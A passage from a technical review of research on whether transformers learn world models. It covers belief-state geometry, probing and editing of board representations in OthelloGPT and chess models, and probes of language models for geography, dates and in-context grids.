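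*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals. If one alternative succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, then an agent whose success rate is at most 10% below the best (at least 67.5%) chooses the worse alternative at most 15% of the time. Averaging makes the assumption much more realistic, because the theorem is no longer vacuous when an agent fails completely on a few goals.

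Nayebi's results for agents that can't see the full state are perhaps the most relevant to sequence models. Different hidden mechanisms can produce identical observations there, so even a very good agent may not reveal the true transition probabilities. Success still requires memory. If two histories call for opposite bets and the tests include those bets, an agent that can't tell the histories apart must bet badly after one of them. The agent doesn't need to preserve distinctions that the tests don't cover. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of what the agent will observe, assuming that the experimenter can restart the environment and repeat the questions.

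### Belief states

We can ask what a network trained on next-token prediction would need to remember, even though it has no goals to choose between. The relevant theory is *computational mechanics*, which Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* applies to Conant and Ashby's paper.

Suppose the data comes from a *hidden Markov process*. At each step the process is in one of several hidden states, and it emits a token and moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. Someone who knows all these probabilities but sees only the tokens usually can't be certain of the hidden state. The best they can do is to keep a *belief state*, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the belief state as a row of numbers, then after the token *x* it becomes

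η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry of *T*⁽ˣ⁾ in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take a process with two hidden states, A and B. It emits 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits 0. After each token it stays in its state with probability 0.9. The first row of *T*⁽¹⁾ is therefore (0.72, 0.08) and the second is (0.02, 0.18). Starting from η = (0.5, 0.5), suppose the first token is 1:

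η*T*⁽¹⁾ = (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02, 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18) = (0.37, 0.13).

The sum is 0.5, so the new belief state is (0.74, 0.26). A second 1 would raise the probability of A to 0.835, while a 0 would lower it to 0.433. If the tokens had come in the order 0, 1 instead of 1, 0, the probability of A would be 0.567, so counting the ones is not enough to determine the belief state.

In Othello, where the moves fix the board, the belief state puts all its probability on one position.

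A predictor that reads one token at a time and can't look back must keep the belief state, or something equivalent, if different belief states imply different futures. A transformer may not need to, because attention gives it access to all the earlier tokens in its input at every step, so it could in principle compute each prediction from scratch in some other way. The theory therefore gives a precise hypothesis about what a transformer might represent, which has to be tested by experiment.

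### The fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. Each token moves the points according to its own rule. Applying the three rules repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller distorted copies of itself.

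Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief state for every input and used linear regression to predict it from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted its predictions for the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. This rules out the possibility that a regression on 64 numbers would produce the fractal from any data.

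Mess3's next-token probabilities closely track its belief states, so a network that predicts tokens well would already have most of the information about the belief state in its output. This makes Mess3 a weaker test than the picture suggests, and the belief state might not be emergent under the 2025 definition.

A second process gives better evidence. It emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and then repeats. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Using linear regression, Shai and colleagues recovered these belief states from the residual stream of all layers together, but not from the final layer alone. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences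 in next-token predictions explained only 31%. So the network represented differences between histories that it didn't need for predicting the next token. The final layer may lose these distinctions because only the next token matters there. However, these regressions don't establish that later computation uses the belief states.

It isn't obvious how a transformer could compute belief states. The formula starts each update from the previous result, whereas an attention layer processes all positions at once and adds up contributions from earlier tokens. In the two-state process, a single 1 raises the probability of A by 0.24 one step later, and this increase shrinks to 0.192 after another step with no new evidence. Adding these effects after two 1s gives a probability of 0.932, but the correct value is 0.835. After three 1s the sum would be greater than 1, so simple addition can't be the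 whole computation.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention heads carry out a partial form of Bayesian updating that can run in parallel. The researchers adjusted the equations for optimal prediction to account for the limits of attention. They could then predict in detail which earlier tokens the heads would attend to, what vectors the heads would add to the residual stream, and the shape of the resulting representations.

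## Board games: reading and editing the represented position

In Othello, the correct belief state is a single board position, so researchers can check exactly what they read from a network and what their edits change. Since 2022 they have done this with OthelloGPT and with similar networks trained on chess, mazes and altered versions of Othello.

### Legal moves without memorised games

The OthelloGPT network that Li and colleagues trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The one they trained on championship games did so 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network did so 93.29% of the time. The championship network had less than 1% as much training data as the random-game network. Strong players also avoid many legal moves, which probably makes the rules harder to infer from their games.

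To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million random games without one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on these games still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games outside its training data. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may also have occurred in training. But the network's input was only the moves, so it would still have had to learn that the different sequences lead to the same position.

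### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify that square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer of the trained network, and at least 26.7% on an untrained network. With one hidden layer, the probes' error fell to 1.7% after layer seven of the trained network, but never below 25.4% on the untrained one.

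The linear probes' error rate suggests that they had learned little more than which squares were occupied, which can be worked out from the list of moves alone. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong on about 47% of squares, so about 47% of squares hold a disc. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about half of the occupied squares, or 23.5% of all squares.

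Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has objected that a nonlinear probe, which has its own hidden layer, may compute some of what researchers credit to the network. That objection applies here, but the comparison with the untrained network limits how much the probe could have computed. An untrained network's activations still carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe couldn't reconstruct the board from them. The trained network might still have computed only partial results, leaving the probe to compute the rest.

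### Mine and yours

The problem was how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the same network classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white.

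Four short games show why this matters. In each of them, square e5 holds a disc.

| Moves played | Player to move | Disc on e5 | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| f5 | White | black | yours |
| f5, f4 | Black | black | mine |
| f5, f6 | Black | white | yours |
| f5, f6, f7 | White | white | mine |

Suppose the network stores two numbers: *m*, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and *t*, which is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe for black has to compute a score *am* + *bt* + *k* that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The four games therefore require

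−*a* − *b* + *k* > 0,
*a* + *b* + *k* > 0,
−*a* + *b* + *k* < 0,
*a* − *b* + *k* < 0.

Adding the first two lines gives *k* > 0, and adding the last two gives *k* < 0, so no choice of weights works, even though the two stored numbers completely determine the colour. A probe with a hidden layer succeeds because it can check whether *m* and *t* match.

Mitchell's objection was therefore partly right about the original result, because the probe's hidden layer was probably converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white. But that conversion requires knowing only whose turn it is. Working out which discs have been flipped is much harder, and a weighted sum of the activations can't do it, so the network must have done it. The relative labels also suit the task, because the same procedure for finding legal moves then works for both players.

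In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same pattern in a network they trained themselves. The table compares their error rates with those of Li and colleagues.

| After layer | Black/white, linear probe (Li) | Black/white, one hidden layer (Li) | Mine/yours, linear probe (Hazineh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
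| 5 | 21.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 22.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 23.1% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

The rise in accuracy from about 91% after the first layer to over 99% in later layers is better evidence that the network tracks flips than the first-layer score is. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. Such heads can record who placed each disc without working out any flips, and that record is correct for the many discs that still belong to whoever placed them.

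### Editing the board

A readable board might still play no part in choosing moves. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations *x* until the probe reported a chosen board *B*′:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*.

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's output, *L* measures how far that output is from *B*′, and α sets the size of each step. The procedure holds the probe fixed and adjusts the activations, the reverse of ordinary training. *B*′ differed from the real board in one square.

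Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method, adding the direction for the desired label to the residual stream. They could do this because their probes were linear, so each label for a square had its own direction. To score an edit, both groups worked out the *N* legal moves on the edited board, took the network's top *N* moves, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

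| Edit | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc by adjusting activations, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc by adjusting activations, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

No legal game can produce the unreachable boards, so the network can't have learned from examples which moves are legal on them. Its success on these boards is strong evidence that later layers compute legal moves from the represented board. Memorised associations between move sequences and replies probably couldn't produce this result.

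Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a given move. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned something about strategy.

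The edits work best when researchers repeat them at several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc after layer five, and the next layer restored its original colour. The edit doesn't change earlier positions in the sequence, and attention brings in information from them that still implies the original board. So OthelloGPT's board is more like a fresh reconstruction from the moves at every turn than a physical board that the network keeps and updates.

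### Boards that later layers do not use

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks of different sizes. A network with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from it. But editing the represented board didn't change the network's predictions as the rules required. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the full eight-layer network did. In the eight-layer network, edits were most effective in the middle layers and early in the game. They had almost no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes were near their most accurate there.

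Part of this follows from the design of the experiment. Only a linear map remains after the final layer, and legality isn't a weighted sum of the contents of the squares, so an edit made there is too late to change the legal moves properly. A one-layer network has no earlier layer to edit. The result still shows that a probe can read a board from a network that makes little use of it, because the one-layer network must produce most of its legal moves without the board that the probe finds.

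The full network may also sometimes find legal moves without using its represented board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were correct, and the earliest at which the top-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common later in the game. It still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

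As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the represented board after move 30 worked, cutting the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, and that only some of them use the represented board. If so, OthelloGPT has both a world model and heuristics, and a successful edit doesn't show that the world model is responsible for every correct prediction.

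### Chess

Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the championship version of OthelloGPT, so it was unclear whether only huge sets of random games produce an editable board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million chess games between people, about 120 times as many games as the Othello championship set. The networks read the games one character at a time and learned to predict the next one. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes correctly classified the contents of 99.6% of squares, choosing from 13 possibilities, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

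Karvonen then chose the piece the network was about to move and erased it from the represented board. The 16-layer network made legal moves at the following rates.

| | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The drop to 85.4% suggests that the edit did more than discourage the network from moving the erased piece, which could have been enough to raise the figure in the last column. The edited network sometimes moved another piece onto the erased piece's square, which is legal only if the erased piece is gone.

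The edits were imprecise, though. Erasing one pawn made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. The success rate rose to about 98% when Karvonen searched for a suitable edit strength in each position, so some failures came from the editing method and not from the network's representation. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength should fall exponentially as the input gets longer.

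Human games also depend on how good the players are. A linear probe on the network's activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in low-rated games from those in high-rated games and added the difference to the network's activations. The win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish barely changed in games from the normal starting position (69.6% to 72.3%), but it rose from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of these random-opening games as low-skill, so the network may have been predicting bad moves because the openings looked like bad players' games. The network represents skill because it helps predict which moves players choose, even though it has no effect on which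 moves are legal.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) describe a later chess experiment with better controls in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They erased a piece and measured the total probability that a 12-layer network then put on legal moves. Linear-probe edits raised this probability from 41.0% to 88.8%. Random vectors of the same length left the network's top-ranked move unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the direction of the edit matters, not just its size.

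In one example, White has a pawn on e4 and Black has answered with a pawn on d5. The network put 75.8% of its probability on capturing that pawn. Davis and colleagues then edited the represented board, moving Black's d5 pawn back to d7 and the e7 pawn to e5 at the same time. White's e4 pawn now had no legal move, and the network put 76% on moving the d2 pawn.

Davis and colleagues also tested whether the activations depend on the position or on the route to it. When different move sequences led to the same position, the activations were more alike than those of randomly paired games, and the difference grew with depth. Their conclusion that the network's representation depends only on the current position is too strong, because two routes to one position usually share many moves, which would make the activations similar anyway. A better comparison would be sequences that share just as many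 moves but end in different positions.

### When linear probes are the wrong tool

Edits based on sparse autoencoders were barely better than no edit at all. Davis and colleagues had expected the autoencoders to separate the board into cleaner features and so allow more precise edits. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features and uses only a few of them at a time to reconstruct the activations. Davis and colleagues suggest that in chess these features mix unrelated pieces and squares.

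In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies and colleagues studied transformers that read a maze as a list of connections between cells. Earlier researchers had struggled to edit the networks' representations of these connections with linear probes. Spies and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders and used decision trees to find which features corresponded to which connection. They also found a reason for the earlier failures. In some of the networks, a probe's direction for a connection overlapped with a feature for the semicolons in the input, so adding that direction changed the semicolon feature too.

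The maze result is weaker evidence than the Othello result that a network has computed a hidden state, because the maze input lists the connections. But it shows that a failed edit can come from a badly chosen direction. Neither tool is reliably better, so researchers have to test each on the network in question.

### Is the board more than 192 separate directions?

A set of linear probes for Othello is just a list of 192 directions, one for each possible content of each square. Nothing in the list says that e4 is next to e5, or that "mine" means the same thing on both. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with this structure. It learns one vector **r** for each square and one vector **f** for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty". From the activations it computes a matrix **B**, and its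 score for content *c* on square *s* is

**r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**_c.

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. Linear probes compressed to about the same size by a standard method reached only 85%, so the saving comes from the division into squares and labels, not just from redundancy. Edits with the new probe left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once.

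The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board. Adjacent squares often have related contents in real games, so some of this could come from the positions rather than the network. To check, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial activations that encoded real positions with random vectors. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between squares for OthelloGPT, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. The network received 60 arbitrary symbols, so it must have learned the extra structure from the games. Lee and colleagues claim only that the linear directions can be factored in this way, not that the network computes with these vectors.

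In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello to look for structure shared across networks. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Training the models on ordinary text first often made them worse at Othello.

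Yuan and Søgaard then learned linear maps from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations had similarities of 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide. It seems weaker, because the models compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Two models might also have similar activations because both encode the list of moves, even if neither represents the board.

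### One network, several sets of rules

A board that depends only on the moves can't tell us much about the rules behind it. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, got around this by changing the rules. They trained transformers on pairs of games, with 20 million random games of each:

- *Classic* is normal Othello.
- *NoMidFlip* flips only the two outermost discs in a flanked line. If a move traps three white discs, the middle one stays white.
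- *DelFlank* removes flanked discs, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.
- *Iago* is normal Othello with the symbols for the squares scrambled.

The networks learned all of these games almost perfectly. Linear probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as the game's own probes. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games were almost the same. For Classic and Iago, they had a similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation raised this to 0.98. Rotation also raises the similarity between random directions, but only to 0.68. Chawla and colleagues then rotated the activations at a single layer while the network processed Classic games, and the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the last.

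Some lists of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so the network has to allow for both possibilities. Chawla and colleagues found that it represented the two games most differently on the squares where their boards were most likely to differ. They traced the choice between the games to a feed-forward block in layer four, one attention head in layer five and the feed-forward block after it.

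Steering these parts changed which rules the network followed. Without steering, among moves legal in only one of the two games, the network put 48% of the probability on moves legal in Classic. Steering towards Classic raised this to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Switching the same parts off had little effect on most predictions, because the two games usually allow the same moves.

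Classic and DelFlank diverge much faster. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Classic after ten moves. On such rare sequences, the network represented the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Representing both boards would rarely have improved its predictions, since the Classic reading was nearly always right. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games in one size of network, so it isn't clear how a network would handle dozens of rule systems mixed in unequal amounts.

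### The position and the rules

Othello has a legality rule, which determines the legal moves on a board, and an update rule, which determines the next board after a move. The editing experiments test the legality rule. When researchers edit the board that the network represents, its predicted moves usually change as the legality rule requires, even for boards that could not occur in a real game. The network could do this with one general procedure or with many narrow rules that each check a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such narrow rules in single neurons. Success on edited boards is limited evidence of how the network would perform on other tasks, since OthelloGPT has transferred poorly to some of them.

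There is less evidence about whether the network updates its represented board from one move to the next. Li and colleagues edited the activations only at the latest move and checked the next prediction, but didn't continue the game to see whether the network built the following board from the edited one. Nanda and colleagues came closer to testing this. They found that OthelloGPT also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the predictions moved towards those for a board where that disc hadn't been flipped, and average errors relative to that board fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

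This was unexpected, because an eight-layer transformer can't apply the flips from up to 60 moves one after another. The representation of flips may be a step in computing the board or a by-product of it. MetaOthello also reports that the represented board varies with the updating rule even when the moves are the same, so the network must have learned something specific to each rule. Neither finding shows what procedure the network uses to turn the moves into a board.

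Cao and colleagues looked for the rules more directly, by feeding OthelloGPT games that contained illegal moves. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that flanked nothing and moves made out of turn. After an illegal move, the activations also tended to change less than usual from one move to the next. A score based on this, which needed no labelled examples, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A network that represents the board could produce both results without representing the rules themselves, because a move's legality follows from the position before it. Cao and colleagues left it to later work to test whether pushing the activations along the probes' directions would make the network break the corresponding rule.

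## Language models trained on ordinary text

Researchers test language models trained on ordinary text on facts with known answers, such as what a beaker holds at some point in a story or where a city is. They can't check these models against the full state of their domain, as they can with OthelloGPT.

### Objects in a story

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), an early study of this kind, probed two models, BART and T5. Both had learned from ordinary text before the researchers trained them further on two small domains, Alchemy and TextWorld. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers and then describe actions that change them. TextWorld generates text adventure games. Probes could recover the states of individual objects from both models in both domains, and this seemed to depend mainly on the models' original training.

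*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) objects that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can extract from it. Its own evaluation, based on a model's predictions, gave results contrary to those from probing. Adding descriptions of the beakers' state to the training text improved predictions of both the state and the text itself, which suggests that a model trained without them tracked the beakers incompletely.

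### Coordinates and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map from a language model in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these recordings to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains on names left out of its training.

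| Names | Number | R² | Ranking error | Ranking error, whole group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

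Probes with a hidden layer did little better, so the information is about as linear as the board in OthelloGPT.

The last two columns address an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves. Llama-2 might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then score well by learning each country's average coordinates from its training labels, even if the model had no map. To test this, they left one country (or state, borough, century, decade or year) at a time out of the probe's training data. For each name in the left-out group, they measured the share of other names that the probe put closer to that name's true position than it put the name itself. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. Leaving out countries more than doubled the error for places worldwide, but the error stayed well below 0.5. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the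 wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, since the model could also have features for larger regions.

They also tested whether the model uses such information. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a neuron whose activity tracked release dates, and they fixed its value while the model completed sentences of the form "*[title]* by *[creator]* was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. This is causal evidence, but only for one neuron and one kind of sentence.

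### How much geography is in the word statistics

Texts about places in the same region share vocabulary about language, food and weather, so word co-occurrence alone carries some geographic information. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much, using the same names and the same kind of probe but replacing Llama-2's activations with static word vectors. These vectors are fixed lists of 300 numbers, computed from the words that tend to appear near each word. A name's vector was the average of its words' vectors, and no network processed it.

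These vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 did much better, but part of its advantage came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz's static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which refer to one place or person each, matched Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter model on year of death and the smaller Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. Most of the transformers' remaining advantage came from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Within a country or century, every representation ordered the names poorly.

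An R² of 0.9 is therefore much weaker evidence of a map than it looks. Barenholtz's baseline doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks a map, and it doesn't apply to the neuron experiment, which changed the model's output.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why co-occurrence produces such tidy shapes. Language models tend to arrange the months in a circle. Suppose that how often months *j* and *k* appear together depends only on the interval between them, counted around the year, so that the table of co-occurrences has entries *c*(*j* − *k*). For any whole number *m*,

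Σₖ *c*(*j* − *k*) e^(2πi*mk*/12) = *ĉ*(*m*) e^(2πi*mj*/12),

where *ĉ*(*m*) doesn't depend on *j*. The table's basic patterns of variation are therefore waves around the year. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval, the strongest pattern after the constant one is the slowest wave, with *m* = 1. A model that compresses the table to its two strongest varying patterns then puts month *k* at (cos 2π*k*/12, sin 2π*k*/12), which is a point on a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales.

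Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle remained. They show that this is expected when a hidden variable, such as the time of year, shapes the statistics of many words at once. Word statistics and the structure of the world are therefore not competing explanations, because the statistics have this form partly as a result of how the world is arranged. But deriving the circle from the statistics of the training text does not establish whether the model uses it.

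### Spatial relations and an invented city

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. They also compared the activation-space direction for each of four diagonal relations, such as "above and left", with the sum of the directions for its two parts. The angle between them averaged about 6° in a low-dimensional part of the activation space, but about 67° in the full space. The researchers then added the direction for a single relation to the activations just before the model answered a question about the object's position. The answer matched the added relation in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind".

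This is weak evidence for a model of space. The sentences state the relation, so a probe may detect little more than the word "above". A direction that merely made the word "left" more likely would also have passed the steering test. A more convincing test would be to change the cup's position in the model's activations and then ask the model about a third object whose position depends on the cup's.

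In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a city with 1,024 places on a grid 100 km across. They further trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences giving the distance and compass direction between two places. The names were arbitrary, so the model couldn't draw on earlier associations. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model's average error on distances for the remaining pairs was 0.11%. A nonlinear probe located places that the probe hadn't been trained on to within 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km before the model was trained on the city.

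Xia and colleagues then trained the model on shortest routes. It gave exactly the right route 84% of the time for pairs of places that had appeared only in routes to or from other places, but never for places absent from all the training routes. Its routes for those absent places still began an average of 5 km from the correct starting point, compared with 49 km for a model not trained on the sentences about distances, so the map learned from those sentences helped.

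The model performed poorly on detours. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 routes that it had predicted correctly and altered one step in each. When they substituted a different road, the model predicted a correct next road only 12% of the time. It recovered more often at points where the training routes frequently turned. It may have lost track of its position, or it may have tracked its position but not learned the roads there. The training also destroyed the model's general language abilities, so the experiment shows what such a network can learn from descriptions but is weaker evidence of what ordinary language models contain.

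### Keeping track of changes

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how models update a state, the part of a world model that the Othello experiments explained least. They trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements.

Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, and the moves are to swap the first two, swap the last two, then repeat both swaps. Applying the moves one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. One can also combine the moves before applying them. Each pair of swaps moves the first object to the end, and doing that twice turns ABC into CAB. A transformer can combine neighbouring moves in one layer, combine the resulting pairs in the next, and so on. The number of moves covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

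Li, Guo and Andreas found evidence of this method in some models. Others seemed to begin with a shortcut, which was to check whether the number of swaps was even or odd. An even number, such as four, can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, so this check rules out half the possible orders. These models worked out the rest by combining moves. To tell the methods apart, the researchers changed the first move and then restored the original activations for more and more of the sequence at each layer. They found no sign that any model worked through the states one at a time.

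The models that used the shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences, and often still got the parity (odd or even) right after they began to get the order wrong. Models of the same design could learn either method depending only on the order of their training data. A model can therefore track accurately using a heuristic, a systematic procedure or both. Combining moves in advance works only if the network can store their joint effect compactly. That is easy for three objects, but in Othello the effect of a move depends on the whole board. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use either method for situations described in ordinary language.

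Input length probably also limits what these models can track. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that, if a standard conjecture about circuits is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track the order of five objects over arbitrarily long inputs. Writing out intermediate steps removes that limit in theory, but when ten models reasoned through five documents with 1,000 room swaps each, three solved every document and five solved at most one.

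### Representations that are present but unused

Models can also form new representations while reading a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid. They then gave models a long list of the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. As the list went on, the models' activations for words on neighbouring squares became more alike, until the activations reflected the layout of the grid.

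The models reliably continued the walk when it was part of their own response, but struggled when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. They represented the grid at least as well in the second case, so their failure was in using that representation.

Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule, such as "two squares down", and asked models to apply it to a new case. Open models of up to 27 billion parameters reached about 40% accuracy on a 4×4 grid and generally did worse on larger ones. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so those models could often learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a context if it plays no causal role in the model's response. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but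 their accuracy also fell sharply on grids.

A representation that has no effect on a model's answers with one prompt can help it answer with another. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples before the question, each with its own random walk and a different assignment of words to squares. This improved performance in nine models from seven families. The examples moved the grid's representation into a different part of the activation space. Erasing that representation also reduced performance more, relative to erasing random directions, when the examples were present. Probe accuracy alone would not have revealed this change, because probes read the grid equally well with and without the examples.

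### Representations a model can put into words

Unlike OthelloGPT, a language model can answer questions about what it represents. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced research on which of a model's representations are available for such reports. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change to the activations *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the final layer at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts:

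*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*_(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying an activation vector by *J*_ℓ and applying the model's output map gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

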